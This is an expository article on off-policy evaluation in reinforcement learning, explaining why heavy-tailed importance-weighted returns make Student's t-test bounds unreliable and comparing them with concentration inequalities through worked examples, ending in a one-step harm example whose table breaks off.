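# Student's t-test and concentration bounds for importance-weighted returns with rare large weights

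## What is being bounded, and where do the rare large values come from?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision-making rule would perform, using only records of decisions made by another rule. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing sequences of actions, when trying out a new rule would be expensive or dangerous. For example, a hospital with years of treatment records might want to know whether an algorithm's proposed way of dosing is any good before a patient receives it. Estimates of this kind are notoriously noisy, so the hospital also needs a bound, meaning a number that the new rule's average result very probably exceeds.

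Statisticians can compute such a bound in two ways. Student's t-test treats the average of the data as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error. A concentration inequality limits how far an average can be from the true mean at a given sample size, without assuming normality but under other conditions. The choice matters more than usual in off-policy evaluation because the numbers being averaged are mostly close to zero and occasionally enormous.

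### The decision and the quantity behind it

The rule is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the full sequence of situations, actions and rewards. The trajectory's return is its total reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 below unless stated otherwise. The behavior policy generated the records, and the evaluation policy is being considered for deployment. The quantity to bound is the evaluation policy's expected return, a fixed but unknown number equal to the average return it would achieve over infinitely many trajectories.

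The deployment rule is then to deploy the evaluation policy only if a lower bound on its expected return exceeds a threshold. A natural threshold is the performance of the policy already in use. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls a new policy safe to deploy only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as the current one. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, requires the same guarantee for policies learned from hospital records.

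The difficulty is that the records contain trajectories in the wrong proportions. Courses of action that the evaluation policy favors turn up too seldom, and ones it avoids turn up too often. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by multiplying each return by an importance weight, which is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy. Write $p_b(\tau)$ and $p_e(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under the behavior and evaluation policies, $w = p_e/p_b$ for the weight and $G$ for the return. Averaging over data from the behavior policy gives

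$$\mathbb{E}_b[wG] = \sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)$$

$$= \sum_\tau p_e(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_e[G].$$

So the product $wG$, the importance-weighted return, has exactly the right mean, provided the behavior policy can take every action that the evaluation policy can. Setting $G = 1$ in the same two lines shows that the weights themselves must average 1. The weight is also easy to compute. The probabilities that belong to the environment (how a patient responds, how a car rolls) appear in both $p_e$ and $p_b$ and cancel, which leaves a product of action probabilities over the $T$ steps of the trajectory:

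$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the evaluation policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\pi_b$ is the same for the behavior policy.

Importance weighting preserves only the mean of the returns, though. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, show that the variance of importance-weighted returns is in general not the variance of returns under the evaluation policy. For example, if every trajectory returns exactly 1, the true returns have zero variance, but the variance of the weighted returns equals the variance of the weights. They also caution that a guarantee on the mean may not be enough when the stakes are high, which seems right, because a bound on expected return would not reveal that a treatment with excellent average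 results kills some patients.

### What a 95% bound says

Let $L$ be a recipe that turns a data set into a number, and let $\mu$ be the expected return. The recipe gives a 95% lower bound if

$$\Pr\big(L(\text{data}) \le \mu\big) \ge 0.95.$$

All the randomness is in the data. If an analyst repeatedly collected a new data set and recomputed the bound, at least 95% of the bounds would fall at or below $\mu$. The remaining 5% is the allowed error rate, δ. Coverage is the share of these repeated samples in which the bound is right, and the error rate is one minus the coverage.

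The 95% describes how often the recipe would give a correct lower bound if it were repeated on new datasets. Suppose it returns 0.8 on the data at hand. The expected return is a fixed number, so it either is at least 0.8 or is not. Thomas describes it as a common misunderstanding to say that the expected return is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95.

If a policy's expected return is below the threshold, its lower bound can exceed the threshold only by being wrong, so a bad policy passes with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a team that tests 100 bad policies, each on fresh data, could see as many as five pass on average. All of those would be bad, so the guarantee does not mean that 95% of the policies that pass are good.

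A bound is exact if there is a proof that its error rate is at most δ under stated conditions. It is approximate if its error rate is only near δ, and only under a further assumption that may be false, such as the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution. A bound is conservative if it is wrong less often than δ allows, usually because it is looser than it needs to be. For example, a lower bound that is always 0 would never be wrong, since returns are never negative, but it would be useless for deciding whether to deploy.

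If each trajectory's score measures harm instead of benefit, the decision-maker wants an upper bound on the expected score and deploys only if that bound is below a tolerated level. Scoring each trajectory as 1 minus its harm turns this into a lower-bound problem. Thomas advises flipping the returns this way before weighting them. Subtracting the weighted returns from their largest possible value instead puts the long tail on the other side, where the concentration inequality in Thomas's work performs badly.

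### Twenty steps between two mildly different policies

Suppose there are two actions at each step, A and B. The behavior policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After one step the weights average 1, as they must, and none exceeds 1.8, so a single step doesn't produce rare large weights.

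When the trajectory runs for 20 steps, a typical record has ten As and ten Bs and a weight of $1.8^{10} \times 0.2^{10}$, about 0.00004, which is also the median. Twenty As give the maximum weight, $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. The mean is still exactly 1, but the second moment (the mean of the squared weight) is $\left((1.8^2 + 0.2^2)/2\right)^{20} = 1.64^{20}$, about 20,000, so the standard deviation is about 140.

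| Number of As in 20 steps | Weight | How often it occurs | Share of the mean | Share of the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | at most 0.24 | 97.9% of trajectories | 1.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15 to 17 | 2.2 to 175 | 2.0% of trajectories | 31.2% | 0.2% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 1 in 5,519 | 28.5% | 2.3% |
| 19 | 14,165 | 1 in 52,429 | 27.0% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 127,482 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12.2% | 78.2% |

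Nearly all of the data contributes about 1% of the mean. Two thirds of the mean comes from trajectories with 18 or more As, which the behavior policy produces about once in 5,000 trajectories, and most of the second moment comes from one sequence that occurs once in a million. A distribution has a heavy upper tail when rare, very large values supply much of its mean or variance, as they do here. Skewness (γ), the third central moment divided by the cubed standard deviation, also measures this lopsidedness. It is 0 for a normal distribution, 2 for an exponential one, and about 730 for these weights.

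A sample of 1,000 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing none with 18 or more As, and such samples have an average weight of about 0.32 instead of 1. The other 18% of samples have averages far enough above 1 to make up the difference, since a single trajectory with 20 As adds 127 to the average. The estimator is unbiased but usually much too low. This error is cautious if the score measures benefit, but dangerous if it measures harm.

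Rare large values arise because the weight is a product of per-step ratios. Its logarithm is a sum of many step terms and so is roughly normal, which makes the weight itself roughly log-normal, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. In the example, the typical weight is multiplied by 0.6 at each step, while the second moment is multiplied by 1.64. The second moment's growth factor at a step is the sum over actions of $\pi_e^2/\pi_b$, which equals 1 only where the policies agree. Growth is much slower when the policies are close. If the evaluation policy took A with probability 0.55, the second moment after 20 steps would be only 1.22.

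Rawat computed the variance of the weight exactly for a simulated home-visiting program. The variance was 2.8 for trajectories of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps, 73,000 for 32 and 5.8 billion for 64. When estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, it was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance had risen by a factor of about 80,000. The estimate missed this increase because the trajectories that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

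The same survey gives an example in which an operator must keep or replace an engine in each of four periods. The behavior policy chooses at random and the evaluation policy is deterministic, so each step multiplies the weight by either 2 or 0. Of twelve logged trajectories, one agreed with the evaluation policy at every step and received a weight of 16, while the other eleven received 0. That one trajectory produced the entire estimate of 2.97, against a true value of 2.05 (returns in this example are not scaled to 1).

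Even in a short trajectory, an action that the behavior policy almost never takes can produce a large weight. If the behavior policy takes an action 1% of the time and the evaluation policy takes it 50% of the time, each occurrence multiplies the weight by 50, so two multiply it by 2,500. Thomas saw this with a nearly deterministic behavior policy, where a few unlikely actions in one trajectory were enough to create an outlier.

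The lengths are much greater with language models. When engineers train a model on responses from an earlier version of it, the earlier version is the behavior policy and each token, a word or a piece of one, is a step. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of the full-response weight grows exponentially with length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that the weights in long agent traces can span several orders of magnitude, so that a few samples dominate the average. Both papers concern training rather than evaluation, but the weight is the same product. For the 0.55 policy above, the weight's second moment grows by only 1% per step, but it would exceed 400 million after 2,000 steps.

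### The measured distribution

Real importance-weighted returns also include the returns themselves, and the policies differ more in some situations than in others. Thomas simulated 500,000 trajectories of a small grid-navigation task with a behavior policy that moved at random. About 70% of the importance-weighted returns were approximately zero, and the largest was 68. With that much data, their average of 0.900 was correct to three decimal places. The range $b$ is the largest value that an importance-weighted return could take. Without special knowledge of the task, the only way to calculate it is to assume the worst ratio at each of 100 steps, which gives about $10^{60}$.

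The most important distribution for comparing the bounds comes from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The paper uses a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must reverse up one slope to gain the momentum to climb the opposite one. Trajectories lasted at most 20 steps. The behavior policy was mediocre, and the evaluation policy came from adjusting it in a direction that should improve it. Across 100,000 trajectories, the importance-weighted returns had a sample mean of 0.191 and a largest observed value of about 316. Their tail was long enough that the paper plots them on a logarithmic axis. The theoretical maximum was about $10^{9.4}$, or 2.5 billion.

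That maximum is far larger than 316, but it is just the largest step ratio raised to the 20th power. The 20th root of 2.5 billion is just under 3, so the evaluation policy is never more than about three times as likely as the behavior policy to take a given action. Thomas and colleagues note that, without knowledge of the task, one cannot rule out a trajectory that has the largest ratio at every step and a return of 1.

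A sample of 100,000 trajectories provides very little information about importance-weighted returns between 316 and 2.5 billion. Suppose returns of one million occurred once in every two million trajectories. They would add 0.5 to the expected return, more than twice the observed mean, but a sample of 100,000 would contain none of them 95% of the time.

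## What does the t-test assume, and why do these returns break it?

A theoretical maximum of 2.5 billion makes any bound that depends on it very wide. Student's t-test has the attraction of not using the range at all. From $n$ importance-weighted returns $X_1, \dots, X_n$ it takes only the sample mean $\bar X$ and the sample standard deviation $s$. The one-sided lower bound with allowed error rate δ is

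$$L = \bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

To get $s$, the analyst adds up the squared differences between the returns and $\bar X$, divides the total by $n-1$ and takes the square root. The ratio $s/\sqrt n$ is the estimated standard error, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is the value that a variable with Student's t distribution and $n-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 0.05, this value is 1.70 with 30 trajectories and 1.65 with 1,000. Adding the second term, instead of subtracting it, gives an upper bound.

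### What makes the bound exact

The error rate is exactly δ when the data are independent draws from one normal distribution. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for its mean and standard deviation. The sample mean is then also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and $s$ is statistically independent of it. The t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar X - \mu}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

The unknown $\sigma$ scales the numerator and denominator of the t-statistic equally and cancels, so the statistic's distribution does not depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$. This holds for any sample of two or more.

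Thomas states the condition as normality of the sample mean. For independent draws from one distribution, this is equivalent to each draw being normal, because Harald Cramér proved that if a sum of independent variables is normal, each variable is too. Importance-weighted returns are never negative, so they cannot be normal, and the t-bound is never exact for them. Thomas accepts this and calls the assumption "false, yet often reasonable".

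The t-test also assumes that $\bar X$ and $s$ are independent, and these returns violate that assumption just as badly. If one return equals $w$ and the other $n-1$ are zero, the mean and the standard error both equal $w/n$. A rare large value therefore raises the mean and the standard error together, which also determines the side on which the t-bound errs.

### A limit with no sample size attached

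The central limit theorem is the usual justification for using the t-test on non-normal data. For a fixed distribution with finite variance, the distribution of $\sqrt n(\bar X - \mu)/\sigma$ approaches the standard normal as $n$ grows. Since $s$ approaches $\sigma$, the t-statistic has the same limit, and the error rate of the t-bound tends to δ.

The central limit theorem describes what happens for a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, so it gives no sample size that is large enough for every distribution. In off-policy evaluation the data set is usually fixed, and the distribution becomes more skewed with longer trajectories or an evaluation policy further from the behavior policy. If the data come from several behavior policies, the theorem also requires, roughly, that no small group of observations contributes a share of the total variance that stays above zero as $n$ grows.

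Thomas reports that statisticians often treat a sample mean as normally distributed once $n$ is at least 30, and considers this quite reasonable with thousands or hundreds of thousands of trajectories. Thomas adds that the error from assuming normality may be minor compared with the error from assuming that the environment never changes.

We can test the rule on the 20-step example, where the behavior policy picks A or B at random. For an evaluation policy that picks A 90% of the time, the normal approximation to the average of 30 weights has mean 1 and standard deviation 26, so it puts 48% of its probability on negative averages, which are impossible. In 53% of actual samples of 30, no weight exceeds 0.24, so the average is less than a quarter of the true mean.

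Averaging $n$ independent values divides the skewness by $\sqrt n$. The exponential distribution has skewness 2, so the mean of 30 exponential draws still has skewness 0.37. Taking that as the standard implied by the rule, one can work out how many trajectories bring the average weight down to the same skewness:

| Evaluation policy's probability of A | Standard deviation of the weight | Skewness of the weight | Trajectories needed |
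|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 114 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 31 | 7,400 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 227 | 390,000 |
| 0.9 | 141 | 728 | 4.0 million |

The rule works for the first policy but is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000 for the last, although both problems have two actions and 20 steps. With 100,000 trajectories, the average weight for the last policy has skewness 2.3, more than a single draw from an exponential distribution.

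Thomas also checked the t-bound by simulation, drawing a million samples at each of several sizes between 5 and 2,000 from a gamma distribution. The error rate approached the allowed 5% as the samples grew. Thomas describes the gamma's upper tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but the gamma's skewness is only 1.4, the same as in the first row of the table. The simulation is therefore good evidence about the t-bound's error rate only when the policies are nearly alike.

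### Finite variance and extreme skewness

The Berry–Esseen theorem supplies the sample size that the central limit theorem lacks. Let $\rho = \mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^3$ be finite and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. Then for every $n$ and every $x$,

$$\left|\Pr\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n(\bar X-\mu)}{\sigma}\le x\right)-\Phi(x)\right| \le \frac{C\rho}{\sigma^3\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the distribution, and 0.48 is large enough. The theorem uses the true $\sigma$. Versions for the t-statistic have the same form with a larger constant.

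When nearly all the spread comes from a long right tail, $\rho/\sigma^3$ is approximately the skewness. For the last policy in the table, the right-hand side exceeds 1 until $n$ passes 120,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing for smaller samples. Guaranteeing probabilities accurate to 0.01 takes 1.2 billion trajectories. This is a worst case over all distributions with the same $\rho$ and $\sigma$, and the actual error may be much smaller. But the $n$ required for a given guarantee grows with the square of the skewness. In this example, each additional step multiplies the required $n$ by 1.93, so four more steps require about 14 times as much data.

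### Infinite variance

Continuous actions, such as the dose of a drug, can produce weights with no finite variance in a single step. Suppose the behavior policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluation policy from one with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The second moment of the weight is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2] = \int \frac{p_e(a)^2}{p_b(a)}\,da$$

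$$= \frac{1}{\sigma_e^2\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\exp\!\left(-a^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}-\frac12\right)\right)da.$$

The integral converges only if $1/\sigma_e^2 > 1/2$, that is, if $\sigma_e^2 < 2$. The second moment is then $1/\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{2-\sigma_e^2}\big)$. It is only 2.3 at $\sigma_e^2 = 1.9$, but it is infinite at 2 and above. The second moment is therefore infinite if the evaluation policy's doses have a standard deviation 42% larger than the behavior policy's. The importance-weighted returns then have infinite variance too, unless the returns shrink toward zero at extreme doses.

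*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) derives the general condition. If the evaluation policy's variance $\sigma_e^2$ is larger than the behavior policy's variance $\sigma_b^2$, the weight's moment of order $k$ is finite only for $k$ below $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_e^2-\sigma_b^2)$. This ratio is the tail index $\alpha$. The probability of a weight above $y$ falls roughly like $y^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. The condition for finite variance is therefore $\sigma_e^2 < 2\sigma_b^2$. The paper's main text gives it as $\sigma_e < 2\sigma_b$, which conflicts with the formula in the paper's appendix.

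If the policies differ only in their means, the weights are log-normal and all their moments are finite, but the second moment is already about 8,100 when the means are three standard deviations apart. If the evaluation policy has the smaller variance, the weights are bounded.

Every sample has a finite $s$, so an infinite variance doesn't show up in the calculation. The t-statistic still converges to a distribution, though not the normal one, because the largest single term is of the same order as the fluctuation of the whole sum and enters both the mean and the standard error. Chen, Kiesel and Woody (2026), in *Studentized inference in randomized experiments*, credit Logan and colleagues (1973) with finding the limits for infinite-variance data. They credit Giné and colleagues (1997) with showing that the t-statistic has a normal limit if and only if the data lie in the normal law's domain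 of attraction, meaning that suitably rescaled sums of them become normal. Data with a tail index below 2 fall outside it.

Two papers from 2026 give coverage figures for nominal 95% two-sided intervals at such indices, but not for importance sampling. Egger, Ji and Wang (2026), in *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows*, study regressions of trade between pairs of countries. They simulated draws from the t-statistic's limiting distribution and counted how often these fell within ±1.96. Chen and colleagues simulated randomized experiments on 4,000 units, half of them treated, in which large errors were equally likely to be positive or negative.

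| Tail index | Evaluation policy's standard deviation with this index (behavior policy's = 1) | Coverage, Egger and colleagues | Mean coverage, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.50 | 92% | 95.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.73 | 89% | 96.4% |
| 1.2 | 2.45 | 84% | 97.3% |

More data did not fix the shortfall in coverage in the trade setting. In finite-sample simulations at index 1.2, Egger and colleagues found coverage of 80.3%, 79.9% and 80.7% with 50, 75 and 100 countries (100 countries give 9,900 pairs). Precision also improves slowly. At index 1.4, ten times as much data makes the estimate 1.9 times as precise, instead of the usual 3.2.

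Coverage moves in opposite directions in the two columns, so the tail index alone does not determine how well the t-test performs. The last column comes from experiments in which each unit has the same error whether treated or not. When Chen and colleagues drew the treated and untreated errors independently, mean coverage at index 1.2 fell to 88.6%, and coverage in the worst of 200 simulated populations was 48%.

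Importance-weighted returns have their whole tail on one side, and a direct calculation suggests they do worse than 84%. Suppose $\sigma_e^2 = 6$, which gives index 1.2, and each sample has 1,000 single-step trajectories that all return 1. In half of these samples, no action is further than 3.4 from zero. The weights in that half average about 0.83 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true mean of 1 is more than three standard errors away.

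### Decisive values that are missing from the sample

The problem in that calculation comes from actions that never occurred. An event of probability $p$ is absent from $n$ independent trajectories with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. It takes about $3/p$ trajectories to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

Suppose a class of trajectories has probability $p$ under the behavior policy and $q$ under the evaluation policy, and each has a return of 1. Their average weight is $q/p$. They contribute $q$ to the mean and, if their weights are equal, $q^2/p$ to the second moment, which alone would give a standard error of about $q/\sqrt{np}$. If the class is so rare that $np$ is below 1, this standard error is larger than $q$. A sample without these trajectories misses their contribution to the mean, but an interval based on the true standard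 deviation would be wide enough to allow for that. The t-test uses the sample standard deviation $s$, which leaves out their contribution too.

In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, when a sample of 1,000 trajectories includes none with 18 or more As, its mean is only about 0.32 and its estimated standard error is around 0.19. The true standard error is 4.45, more than 20 times as large, so the sample mean looks much more precise than it is. It takes about 15,000 trajectories to have a 95% chance of including one with 18 or more As, and 3.1 million to have the same chance of including the single sequence of 20 As.

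The most extreme case is a sample in which every value is the same. In the engine-replacement example, a logged trajectory matches the evaluation policy with probability 1/16 and otherwise has weight zero. A sample of twelve trajectories contains no match 46% of the time. The mean and standard error are then zero, so the t-test's upper and lower bounds are also zero at any confidence level.

Chen and colleagues prove a close analogue for randomized experiments. One participant has an enormous outcome if treated and zero if not, and everyone else's outcomes are ordinary. If that participant lands in the control group, neither the estimate nor its standard error reflects the enormous outcome, and the interval misses the true average effect. Coverage therefore tends to the fraction of participants treated. With 20,000 participants and a nominal level of 95%, coverage was 50.2% when half were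 treated and 19.8% when a fifth were. Real data can come close to this. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, one person out of 5,477 accounts for about a third of the residual variation in second-year medical spending.

An analyst who knew the skewness could in principle correct for it by adjusting the quantile. But if a rare, large return is missing from the sample, no adjustment computed from the sample can recover it without an assumption about the tail.

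### Why bounded weights are not enough

If there are finitely many actions, the behavior policy gives each one a probability above some $c > 0$, and trajectories last at most $T$ steps, then no weight can exceed $(1/c)^T$. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) makes an assumption of this kind to keep the noise in its estimates bounded. This assumption rules out infinite variance, so the central limit theorem applies, because if every $X$ lies between 0 and $b$, then $X^2$ is at most $bX$ and the second moment is at most $b\mu$.

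The problem is the size of $b$. With $c = 0.01$ and 20 steps, the upper limit on the weight is $10^{40}$. Boundedness also limits the Berry–Esseen ratio $\rho/\sigma^3$, but only to about $b/\sigma$ when $b$ is large, so the theorem may not guarantee a good approximation until $n$ is far above $(b/\sigma)^2$. The weights in the 20-step example are all bounded, but with the 0.9 policy the example still has extreme skewness and missing values.

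Limiting the actions can make an infinite variance finite without changing the typical sample. In the example with $\sigma_e^2 = 6$, suppose both policies may only choose doses between −6 and 6. The largest possible weight is then about 1.35 million, and every moment is finite. But half of all samples of 1,000 had no dose beyond 3.4 even without this limit, so their averages and standard errors are practically the same as before. The t-test fails on them in the same way, although the t-statistic's limiting distribution is now normal.

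### Two research groups that rejected the t-test

Metelli and colleagues needed a lower bound for an algorithm that repeatedly searches for the policy with the highest bound. They rejected Student's t because it relies on a large-sample approximation and because the variance it uses must be estimated by importance sampling, which adds uncertainty. They instead chose an inequality that assumes only that the weights have finite variance.

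Their second reason is stronger, because the variance is much harder to estimate than the mean. The accuracy of $s^2$ depends on the fourth moment of the weights. For the Gaussian policies above, that moment is finite only if $\sigma_e^2$ is below 4/3, which means the spread must be less than about 15% wider than the behavior policy's. For the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, the fourth moment is finite, but estimating the variance to within 10% (one standard deviation of $s^2$) takes about 64 million trajectories, compared with about 2 million to estimate the mean to the same relative accuracy.

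Chandak and colleagues forecast a policy's performance in a changing environment by fitting a trend to importance-weighted estimates from past episodes. An interval around the forecast based on Student's t distribution would require normal errors with equal variances. They expected neither, since different behavior policies produce estimates with different variances and importance sampling makes the estimates skewed and heavy-tailed. They also note that the coverage error of t-based intervals shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. That is the standard rate for a one-sided bound on skewed data. In a symmetric two-sided interval, the leading errors at the two ends cancel, and the remaining error shrinks like $1/n$ if enough moments are finite.

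They kept the t-statistic, dividing the forecast's error by its estimated standard error, but took the quantiles from resampled data instead of Student's table. In a simulated recommender system with a 5% target, their method deployed a worse policy 0%, 4.7%, 6.4% and 6.6% of the time as the rate of change increased. None of the variants they compared used Student's quantiles, so we can't tell from the experiment how much replacing them helped. The method also still uses the estimated standard error, which is too small when the sample lacks the decisive trajectories.

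## On which side does the t-test err?

When a sample lacks the trajectories with the largest weights, its mean and standard error are both too low. The t-test's upper bound adds a multiple of the standard error to the mean, so it can fall far below the true mean. The lower bound also falls, but it is still correct because it is below the true mean. When a sample has more than its share of these trajectories, its mean is too high, but its standard error is also larger. The lower bound subtracts a multiple of that larger standard error, so it often stays below the true mean. As a result, the lower bound is wrong less often than δ allows, and the upper bound is wrong more often.

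### Why the mean and the standard error rise together

For independent draws from one distribution, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance $s^2$ is exactly the third central moment divided by $n$. Dividing this by the standard deviations of $\bar X$ and $s^2$ gives, in large samples,

$$\text{corr}(\bar X, s^2) \approx \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\kappa+2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by $\sigma^4$, minus 3. The sample size cancels, so more data does not weaken the link. The correlation is 0 for a normal distribution and 0.63 for a gamma distribution with shape 2, the one Thomas simulated. For the 20-step weights with the 0.9 policy it is 0.91.

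Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that when the data have a long right tail, the sample mean is skewed to the right, but the t-statistic is twice as skewed to the left and has a negative mean. This happens because a large observation raises $s$ proportionally more than it raises $\bar X$. Owen (2025) notes in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* that if one observation grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the t-statistic tends to 1. A 95% lower bound is wrong only if the t-statistic exceeds about 1.65, so a single enormous weight cannot make it wrong.

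Hesterberg argues that when a sample contains a few huge values, the confidence interval should reach further above the sample mean than below it, even though an analyst may suspect that those values have made the mean too high. Huge values are evidence of a long right tail, and the sample may contain too little of that tail. For a sample mean with skewness 2/3, Hesterberg calculates that a correct 90% interval reaches 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above. The t-test interval reaches about 1.64 in both directions.

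### The size of the error

Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, worked out how the coverage of several kinds of interval departs from its nominal level as $n$ varies. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, restates the one-sided formula and adapts the two-sided one to Student's t. Let $z_\alpha$ be the standard normal quantile and $\varphi$ the standard normal density. Then

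$$\Pr\!\left(\mu \le \bar X + z_\alpha\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\right) = \alpha - \frac{\gamma\,(2z_\alpha^2+1)}{6\sqrt n}\,\varphi(z_\alpha) + \text{terms of order } \frac1n.$$

Using Student's quantile instead of the normal one changes only the terms of order $1/n$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the formula gives the coverage of the 95% upper bound. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $z_\alpha$ is negative and the formula gives the error rate of the lower bound. In both cases $z_\alpha^2$ is 2.71 and $\varphi(z_\alpha)$ is 0.103, so to first order

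$$\text{error rate of the lower bound} \approx 0.05 - \frac{0.11\,\gamma}{\sqrt n},$$

$$\text{error rate of the upper bound} \approx 0.05 + \frac{0.11\,\gamma}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $2z^2+1$ combines the two distortions Hesterberg describes. The t-statistic's mean of $-\gamma/(2\sqrt n)$ contributes 3, and its skewness of $-2\gamma/\sqrt n$ contributes $2(z^2-1)$.

If the analyst knew the true $\sigma$ and used it in place of $s$, the lower bound's error rate would be about $0.05 + 0.03\gamma/\sqrt n$ and the upper bound's about $0.05 - 0.03\gamma/\sqrt n$, because only the skewness of the sample mean would distort them. Estimating $\sigma$ from the same data reverses the sign of each deviation from $0.05$ and makes it nearly four times as large.

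For the gamma distribution with shape 2, γ is 1.41. With 20 observations, the formula gives an error rate of about 1.5% for the lower bound and 8.5% for the upper, against an allowed 5% for each. Including the terms of order $1/n$ raises these rates to about 2.5% and 9.5%. In Thomas's simulations of this distribution, the lower bound was also conservative in small samples.

In a 90% two-sided interval the first-order errors cancel, since 1.5% and 8.5% add up to the allowed 10%. The interval can therefore have coverage very close to 90% even though one end is wrong almost six times as often as the other. Hesterberg objects to judging intervals by their total coverage, because almost all findings in practice are one-sided and an error at one end does not make up for an error at the other. This objection applies fully to a deployment decision, which uses only one of the two bounds.

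The first-order formula works well when skewness is mild. In Hesterberg's simulations of exponential data, which have skewness 2, it took 4,815 observations to bring each one-sided error of a 95% interval within 10% of its nominal 2.5%. The formula gives about 4,600. Hesterberg also examined 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon. The t interval for these data fell entirely below the true mean 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%, and reducing this 39% excess to 10% would take about 16 times as much data.

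### Where the formula breaks down

An error rate cannot be negative, but the first-order formula gives a negative one for the lower bound whenever $n$ is below about $4.9\gamma^2$. Bringing both error rates within one percentage point of 5% takes about $121\gamma^2$ trajectories. For the 20-step weights, these thresholds are:

| Evaluation policy's probability of A | Skewness of the weight | Predicted lower-bound error is negative below | Both errors are within one point of 5% above |
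|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.4 | 10 trajectories | 240 trajectories |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 74 | 1,800 |
| 0.7 | 31 | 4,800 | 119,000 |
| 0.8 | 227 | 250,000 | 6.3 million |
| 0.9 | 728 | 2.6 million | 64 million |

Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, cites a guideline by Boos and Hughes-Oliver that $n$ should be at least $(5.66\gamma)^2$ for a nominal 95% two-sided interval to cover the mean at least 94% of the time. For the 0.9 policy, that is 17 million trajectories instead of 64 million.

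With 1,000 trajectories from the 0.9 policy's problem, the formula gives error rates of −249% and 259%, which are meaningless except for their signs. A direct calculation, with every return equal to 1, shows that the upper bound is wrong in nearly three quarters of samples and the lower bound in fewer than one in 10,000. The formula treats skewness as a small correction to a normal distribution, which makes sense only if the decisive trajectories appear many times in each sample. The sequence of 20 As appears about 61 times on average in a sample of 64 million trajectories, but only two or three times in a sample of 2.6 million.

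According to Owen, Hall's expansions require eight finite moments and a distribution whose possible values do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid. For Gaussian policies with the same mean, the weight has eight finite moments only if the evaluation policy's standard deviation is less than 7% larger than the behavior policy's.

Heavy tails can make the expansion inaccurate even when every moment is finite. Owen compared Hall's formulas for bootstrap intervals with simulations at sample sizes around 18 and found close agreement for every distribution except a log-normal with a skewness of only 6.2, for which the predicted coverage was negative. The weights of long trajectories are roughly log-normal and usually far more skewed, so the formula often predicts the size of the t-test's error poorly, though it is still a good guide to which side the test errs on.

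### A harmful action that appears once in a thousand trajectories

In a simple one-step example, the behavior policy takes a certain action with probability 0.001, and the evaluation policy takes it with probability 0.5. The action always causes harm of 1, and the only alternative causes none, so the evaluation policy's expected harm is 0.5. The harmful action's weight is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so a trajectory from the behavior policy has an importance-weighted harm of 500 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise.

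In a sample of 1,000 trajectories, everything depends on how often the harmful action occurs:

| Occurrences in 1,000 trajectories | Share of samples | Estimated harm | t lower bound (95%) | t upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 0.5 | −0.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 1.0 | −0.16 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 2.0 | 0.36 | 3.64 |
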